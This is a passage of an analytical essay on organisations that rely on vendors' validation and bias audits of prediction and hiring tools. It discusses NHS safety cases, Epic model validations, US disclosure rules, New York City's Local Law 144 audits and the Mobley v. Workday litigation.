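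A trust can also rely on work it has never seen. One organisation said it did not request the manufacturer's case when buying software, but that "suppliers should provide this by default". It assumed without evidence that the supplier had done the check, much like the app developers who thought Google was checking for them. Other organisations gave more mundane reasons. One had begun its safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Another reviewed old software only during further development or after a serious incident. Some thought the standards covered very little, and one counted just five core record systems. Trusts reported having between three and 1,115 tools, which suggests that they disagree about what to count. Oskrochi and colleagues did not set out to find the causes, and a few written comments can't show which was most common.

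Safety cases also don't measure safety directly. Oskrochi and colleagues accept that some are lightly edited templates or unchanged copies of another organisation's case, so even the 17.3 per cent may overstate how many trusts had thought about their own risks. On the other hand, a trust could have tested a tool properly and lost the paperwork. Two members of the team have a financial interest in the subject because they provide paid clinical safety services, though the counts come from the NHS organisations.

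The case of QRISK2, a heart-disease risk calculator, shows more clearly what can happen when nobody checks. From 2009 until 2016, errors in how one supplier's software matched medical codes gave between 260,000 and 270,000 patients wrong scores. Because the fault was common to the supplier's customers, any one of them could have found it for everybody by comparing the software's scores with correctly calculated ones.

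Oskrochi and colleagues call the two standards legal requirements, which is a little too strong. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since provided for stronger duties by replacing "have regard to" with "must comply" (in force since July 2025) and allowing standards to bind IT suppliers as well (in force since 5 February 2026). The current versions do not yet use these powers, but NHS England is reviewing both standards and thinks future revisions are likely to.

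A binding duty on suppliers should lead manufacturers to write more safety cases, but it won't by itself make trusts write theirs. No central body currently monitors whether trusts do. Participants in NHS England's focus groups, including manufacturers and clinical safety officers, wanted better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for ignoring the standards.

### How researchers score a prediction tool

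Many hospitals never learn how well a model they bought works for their own patients, but some have tested one and published the result. These tests are external validations, which test a model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. They usually report an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome, such as death within a year, than to a randomly chosen one who did not.

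Suppose a model scores five patients' risk of dying within the year from 0 to 100. The two who die have scores of 80 and 40, and the three who survive have 60, 30 and 10. There are six ways to pair a patient who dies with one who survives. The AUC is the share of such pairs in which the patient who dies has the higher score. That is true of every pair except the 40 and the 60, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

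The AUC depends on the patients as well as the model. If we add two healthy people with scores of 5 and 2, who both survive, there are ten pairs and the model gets nine right, so the AUC rises to 0.90. The model is the same, but some of the comparisons are now easy. A vendor that tests on all adults will therefore tend to report a higher AUC than a specialist clinic will find, even if nothing has gone wrong.

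### A mortality score at Stanford

Epic's End of Life Care Index estimates an adult's risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can discuss future care early enough. Epic reported an AUC of 0.89 to 0.90 at three test sites, and 0.86 for cancer patients. Cancer doctors at Stanford noticed that some of their patients' scores did not seem very accurate.

*Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer et al., 2025) then tested the index on 1,283 Stanford outpatients whose cancer had spread, 297 of whom died within a year. The AUC was 0.73. Part of the drop from 0.86 probably comes from the choice of patients, since all of them were seriously ill and there were no easy comparisons with healthier people. But a model Stanford had built for such patients scored 0.82 on the same group, so much better predictions were possible.

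The difference matters when deciding which patients to call in for a conversation. The index marked 484 patients as high risk, and 186 of them (38 per cent) died within the year. Gensheimer and colleagues report 65 per cent for the same number of patients picked by Stanford's model, which is impossible because it would mean about 315 deaths and only 297 patients died in total. Their other figures imply about 46 per cent, a smaller but still useful improvement.

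Most hospitals could not copy Stanford's solution. Stanford's model uses the hospital's own procedure codes and phrases from its doctors' notes, so it would not work well elsewhere, and building a similar model takes a specialised team. A hospital without such a team could still have used Epic's description of the index, which the company gives to customers but does not publish. In it, Epic warns that the index may work less well for cancer patients because it does not account for the stage of the cancer. A hospital that read this would still have needed to test the index locally, but would have known to start with cancer patients.

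### Epic's models across 34 sites

Stanford's result is not unusual. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined 22 external validations of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget reports these average AUCs:

| Epic model | What it predicts | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Unplanned intensive care or death on the ward | 0.79 |
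| End of Life Care Index | Death within a year | 0.76 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model | Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Patient No-Show Model | Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, they fell below the range Epic gave for statistical uncertainty. An AUC of 0.65 means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model scores the wrong patient higher about a third of the time.

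These averages may make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. Doctors have more reason to test a tool they already doubt, as at Stanford, and a disappointing result may be easier to publish than an unsurprising one. The studies also differed widely in their patients and methods, so a hospital can't assume that the averages apply to it.

Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. Its current sepsis model can adapt to local conditions, and according to Epic, a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* independently validated it at four health systems. The company also agreed that such tools benefit from local validation. The reply is a fair objection to judging the current sepsis model by the 0.65. It also suggests that a vendor can take over some of the local work by building a product that adjusts to each site. Still, hospitals used the older models, and any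 that relied on the higher figures Epic supplied would have expected better predictions than they were getting. Lenders in the adapted version of Tsoy's model made the same mistake.

### Why a weaker model can still help

The number of alarms a hospital should expect depends on how common the condition is and on the score that triggers an alert, so the hospital cannot work it out from an AUC. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers 331,061 visits to two children's emergency departments after they introduced a vendor's sepsis alert. Only 1,114 of those visits, about one in 300, involved sepsis.

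An alert that caught 80 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other visits would find 891 children with sepsis and raise about 16,500 false alarms, so only about one alert in 20 would be right. A higher alert threshold would give nurses fewer false alarms to check but miss more sick children. The best setting depends on how many nurses are on duty and how long each check takes, which the hospital knows much better than the vendor does.

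At the two departments, the model performed worse than the vendor had reported, but care got faster after its introduction. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the team to meet about the child. The average time to the first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes, and the time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, though the second change was on the border of statistical significance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1 per cent (45 of 741) to 4.7 per cent (52 of 1,114), which could easily be chance.

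The study compared one period with an earlier one and had no comparison group, so other changes in care could have contributed. Even so, a hospital that rejected the tool because of its disappointing accuracy might have given up a real benefit. That benefit also depended on the departments, which had to choose a threshold and organise a response. The vendor's and departments' efforts were complements here, since a better model would help little if nobody responded to the alerts, and the team meetings would start later without them.

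### What American vendors have to disclose

US rules currently require vendors to provide information like Epic's warning about the stage of a patient's cancer. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says that developers of certified health records software had to make plain-language information about their decision-support tools available by the end of 2024, including who developed and funded each tool, its purpose, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary, counts 31 required items for predictive tools, including how the developer validated the tool and how well it performs. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

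Both duties are about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule usually called HTI-5, reduces what software must do to earn federal certification. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, so vendors still have to disclose until then. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements but removed 14, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule kept the proposal to end the AI disclosures.

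According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. Most commenters opposed the plan. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems the better argument, since a description of training data would be much more useful to a purchasing committee than to a doctor treating patients. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

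Neither side had much evidence on whether disclosure leads hospitals to test more. The increase in testing between 2023 and 2024 doesn't show whether it does, because hospitals answered the second survey between April and September 2024, before vendors had to comply.

Some disclosure will probably continue without the rule. Epic's descriptions of its mortality index date from 2020 and 2022, well before disclosure was required, and Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. A large hospital group can insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital is less likely to get them. The independent hospitals that already do the least testing would then also have the least information about the tools they had bought.

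The repeal makes it possible to find out whether a vendor's documents replace a hospital's own tests or encourage them. As the documents become scarcer, hospitals should test more if they had been relying on them in place of testing, and less if the documents had helped them decide what to test. The American Hospital Association's survey could detect the change, but only if it asked about bought models and models built in-house separately. The repeal doesn't change what hospitals know about the models they built, so their testing of those models would show how testing would have changed without it.

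## Employers that rely on vendors' bias audits

American hospitals can largely choose whether to test a prediction tool on their own patients, but under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer is responsible for this audit, but the vendor can commission one and share it with its customers. Employers have to publish the results, so researchers can partly observe what deployers do when a provider's test can satisfy their own legal duty.

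### What Local Law 144 requires

The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort candidates. A bias audit compares how the software treats men and women, people of different races and ethnicities, and combinations of these, such as Asian women. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, then divides it by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

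For tools that only give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the vendor is not responsible for the audit but may have an independent auditor do one. The law doesn't require anyone to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Employers nevertheless watch for ratios below 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

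The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the city does not approve auditors, and the companies choose their own, as factories did under Gujarat's ordinary system for pollution audits.

### Audits built on other employers' data

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a combined audit only if it gave the auditor records from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum for the employer's share of the data, and the employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

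The city clearly expected vendors to organise such audits. In one of the rule's worked examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor the records it has collected from several employers. The women's ratio across those records is 0.979. The example doesn't show the ratio for any single employer, and the rule doesn't require the auditor to report one.

A combined ratio can hide a serious problem, as an invented example with two employers shows.

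| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.95 |
| Both together | 250 of 500 (50%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 0.96 |

Employer A is far below the four-fifths threshold, but it can lawfully publish the combined ratio of 0.96 because it contributed its records. Employer B has four times as many applicants, so its results largely determine the combined ratio. If the selection rates stayed the same, A would have to account for about 56 per cent of the applicants before the combined ratio fell below 0.8.

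Combining records can also create a false alarm. Suppose employer C has 100 male and 400 female applicants and selects 10 per cent of each group, while employer D has 400 male and 100 female applicants and selects 50 per cent of each group. Together they select 210 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women. The women's selection rate is 0.43 times the men's because most of the women applied to employer C, which selects a smaller share of its applicants.

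Audits of scoring tools have a further problem, because they compare how many men and women score above the median, and employers don't all use the median as their cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00. An employer that interviews everyone above the median has no gap between men and women. But if another employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, its ratio is 0.33. The vendor's audit is the same for both, and only the employers know which cut-off they use.

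The first two problems would be easy to fix. An auditor who has received A's records can calculate A's ratio in minutes and print it beside the combined one. Fixing the cut-off problem would require A to tell the auditor how it uses the scores.

### How many employers have published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of hiring tools. Only 11 employers had published both.

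These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, some may notify candidates by email, and some may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Job seekers can't check whether an employer has judged its own hiring process correctly.

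Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. To comply, another had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues call the general situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer's silence is lawful.

Sharing reports was already common among the few employers that did publish. The 18 reports included only 13 different ones, because some employers posted the same report as their vendor or as another of its customers. *Null Compliance* states that the rule requires each employer to publish a unique report, but this seems to be a mistake, because the city's notice explicitly allows several employers to rely on the same audit if they contribute their data.

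The study has no record of what these employers did before the law, so it cannot show whether the duplicates are cases where the vendor's test replaced the employer's. An employer's website would look the same whether it had never tested its software before posting the vendor's audit or had cancelled its own yearly test because the vendor's audit was enough. The first employer has gained some information, however general, while the second would be a case of crowding out.

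### What auditors found when they asked for data

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved in New York's audits. Several described vendors as an obstacle. The law requires the employer to have the tool audited, but the vendor often controls the data, and some vendors did not want to release information about their products or users. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors also hindered the audits. One auditor called vendor cooperation "key" and said they had to be aggressive to get the data.

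This makes the vendor's own audit more attractive for a practical reason unrelated to trust. An employer that wants a separate audit may have to argue with the vendor for weeks, whereas the shared audit is ready to post.

The interviews also suggest that audits add bias testing at some companies. One auditor said that clients who got a bad result first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted it. Another had clients who collected no data on ethnicity or gender and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Companies like these presumably hadn't tested carefully for bias themselves before the audit. The interviewees sell audits and related services, so they have an interest in stressing how much clients learn. The interviews also can't show how common such cases are.

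Some of the added testing had little value. The city forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said auditors often infer them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed half of its applicants were women, because about half of the population is. Another interviewee pointed out that the guidance on choosing data is loose enough to let a dishonest auditor pick records that give excellent results.

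### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the largest study of the audits themselves. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies.

Several employers appeared to have published results from the same analysis without saying so. Gerchick and colleagues call these results "silent duplicates", and think it likely that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington share analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits in which they found duplicates. The rule allows employers to share an analysis if they contributed their data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted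 the results.

A quarter of the reports did not clearly use records from real hiring. In 16 per cent, the auditor used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The city sets no standards for test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number program, so their audits couldn't show how the tool scores people. One set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. In another 9 per cent of reports, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the kind of data used.

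Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must satisfy:

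s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the women's reported ratio is 0.90. If the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the women's selection rate could be from 45/150 = 30 per cent to 95/150 = 63 per cent. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the women's ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.27.

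For 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check this way, the lower limit was below 0.8. They acknowledge that these limits are extreme, because the applicants whose race or sex is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent. An employer can reduce this uncertainty by persuading more applicants to state their race and sex, something the vendor's auditor can't do on the employer's behalf.

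Even with these weaknesses, the audits did find gaps, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios were that low, because a single audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations). A small share of low ratios is therefore enough to put at least one in many of the audits.

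Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups. In the city's worked example of a vendor's audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, seven of whom the tool selected. If it had selected eight, their ratio would have been 0.90 instead of 0.79.

### How the city checked the audits

An employer has little reason to examine a vendor's audit closely if nobody else will. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, in a December 2025 review, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective".

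The city had reviewed 32 companies that researchers had identified as publishing audits. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city found one compliance problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same group. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the possible problems concerned the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Their firm, DCI, conducted the duplicated audits, so it has a commercial interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

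The 17 are possible violations, not companies, and nobody has established how many were real. But the companies reviewed had all published something, so they are probably among the more careful ones. The total combines vendors' audits with those that employers commissioned, so it can't show which were better.

The city relied mostly on complaints, which were very rare. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaints line, most of their calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and the Comptroller's office noted in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that they are often unaware that AI tools are screening them.

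The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The accepted recommendations include reviewing audits better and monitoring whether employers renew them each year. The city refused to set up a process for finding violations proactively, so it is still unlikely to contact an employer that posts nothing unless somebody complains.

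### The case for testing at the vendor

Many small employers can't do a useful bias test alone. Suppose a firm a tenth of A's size selects five of ten men and three of ten women. Its ratio is also 0.60, but it would have been 1.00 if the firm had selected one more woman and one fewer man. With so few applicants, the firm can't tell a biased tool from bad luck. For employer A, with 200 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The small firm would learn more from a combined audit than from its own records.

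The rule also lets employers rely on a combined audit when they don't need one. In another of its examples, an employer that has used a tool for three years has enough records for a statistically significant audit of its own, but may still rely on a combined audit if it hands over those records. The city could have required such an employer to publish its own ratio and allowed combined audits only for employers with too few applicants. This would have exposed A's problem and kept most of the benefit for small firms.

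The other main argument for vendor audits is that a vendor can fix a problem for all its customers at once, such as a tool that marks applicants down for attending a women's college. But the vendor can't remove a gap in selection rates that comes from an employer's choice of cut-off unless it also takes control of the cut-off.

It is hard to tell from the published audits whether vendors made such repairs. Gerchick and colleagues could match 13 of the 25 2023 reports with a 2024 report on the same tool and employer. In almost all the pairs, both reports used the same auditor and type of data, but some pairs covered the same period twice, while in others the later report added newer records. The reports also lacked version numbers or other signs of whether the tool had changed. A higher ratio in 2024 could mean that the vendor had repaired the tool, that different people had applied, or that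 the auditor had chosen different records.

Groves and colleagues found that some auditors advise clients on reducing bias, so some vendors may well have fixed their tools after an audit without publicizing it. But the law doesn't require vendors to fix anything, and an employer that finds a problem has to persuade its vendor to act. An employer with 50 staff has little influence over a vendor with thousands of customers. A vendor could show that an audit had led to a repair by publishing ratios for the same employers before and after a numbered update.

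### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's liability

Vendors would have a stronger reason to repair their tools if courts held them liable for discrimination. The main US test of that liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, rather than the employers that had turned him down. He alleges that its screening tools disadvantaged him because of his race, age and disability. The court has not yet decided whether they did.

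In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to go forward on behalf of a group. She saw the critical issue as whether Workday's system disadvantages applicants over 40, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants could try to prove that with common evidence, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. In 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring this kind of claim. That July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

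A ruling on 22 June 2026 bears most directly on how vendors and employers share liability. Workday argued that under California's discrimination law it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this and held that a company that carries out regulated activities on an employer's behalf is directly liable for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The ruling concerned whether the claims could proceed, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them. If they succeed, the vendor would be liable in addition to the employer, not in its place, so an employer couldn't assume it was safe because its vendor could also be sued.

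An earlier ruling makes it harder for outsiders, including a vendor's customers, to learn what the vendor's bias tests found. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge decided that Workday did not have to hand over its internal bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, which made them confidential. Workday had stated in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests did not oblige it to reveal them.

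The protection has limits. PYMNTS, summarising an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays confidential. Vendors that follow similar advice may test more but tell their customers less about it.

The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' data on applicants. Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and the judge decided that Workday did not control it. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Workday and these customers each had a legal reason for their position, but as a result neither readily produced the records needed to test the tool.

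Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the group. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

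Workday also stresses that each customer decides whether to turn on the features and how to configure them. That may be a good defence, but it also gives employers good reason not to rely on a shared audit. If customers' settings differ so much that a court can't judge their applicants' claims together, one combined ratio is unlikely to describe every employer's results. Lin's 2025 ruling instead treats the effect of Workday's system as something that common evidence could show. Both views could be partly right, because a tool can have a general bias that some employers' settings make worse.

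### State rules and employers' own tests

Several states have also changed the legal risk for employers that rely on a vendor. California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to hiring tools, including those a vendor runs for an employer. The rules don't require a bias test, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether one was done, how recent and thorough it was, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that received a vendor's audit but didn't read it would be in a weak position on the last point.

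*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers presumably cannot defend themselves by blaming the vendor's software either.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, gave separate duties to developers and deployers. The original text required deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to assess the systems' impact. It excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees if, among other conditions, they made the developer's assessment available to the people affected. This exemption resembles the EU's permission to rely on a provider's assessment, but covers only small organisations, which have the best case for needing it. In 2025 Colorado postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and legislators continued to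 debate its contents. The 2024 text therefore shows how a law could divide this work, but is a less reliable guide to Colorado employers' current duties.

None of these rules or rulings is evidence that employers now test more. To find out, researchers would need employers' test records from before and after a change in the law. California requires employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years. Those records could help, but they are mostly private.

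The New York studies suggest that liability affects what employers publish. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although they couldn't establish why. At $1,500 a day, the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a client to risk the fine, and employers with the worst results would have the most reason to do so.
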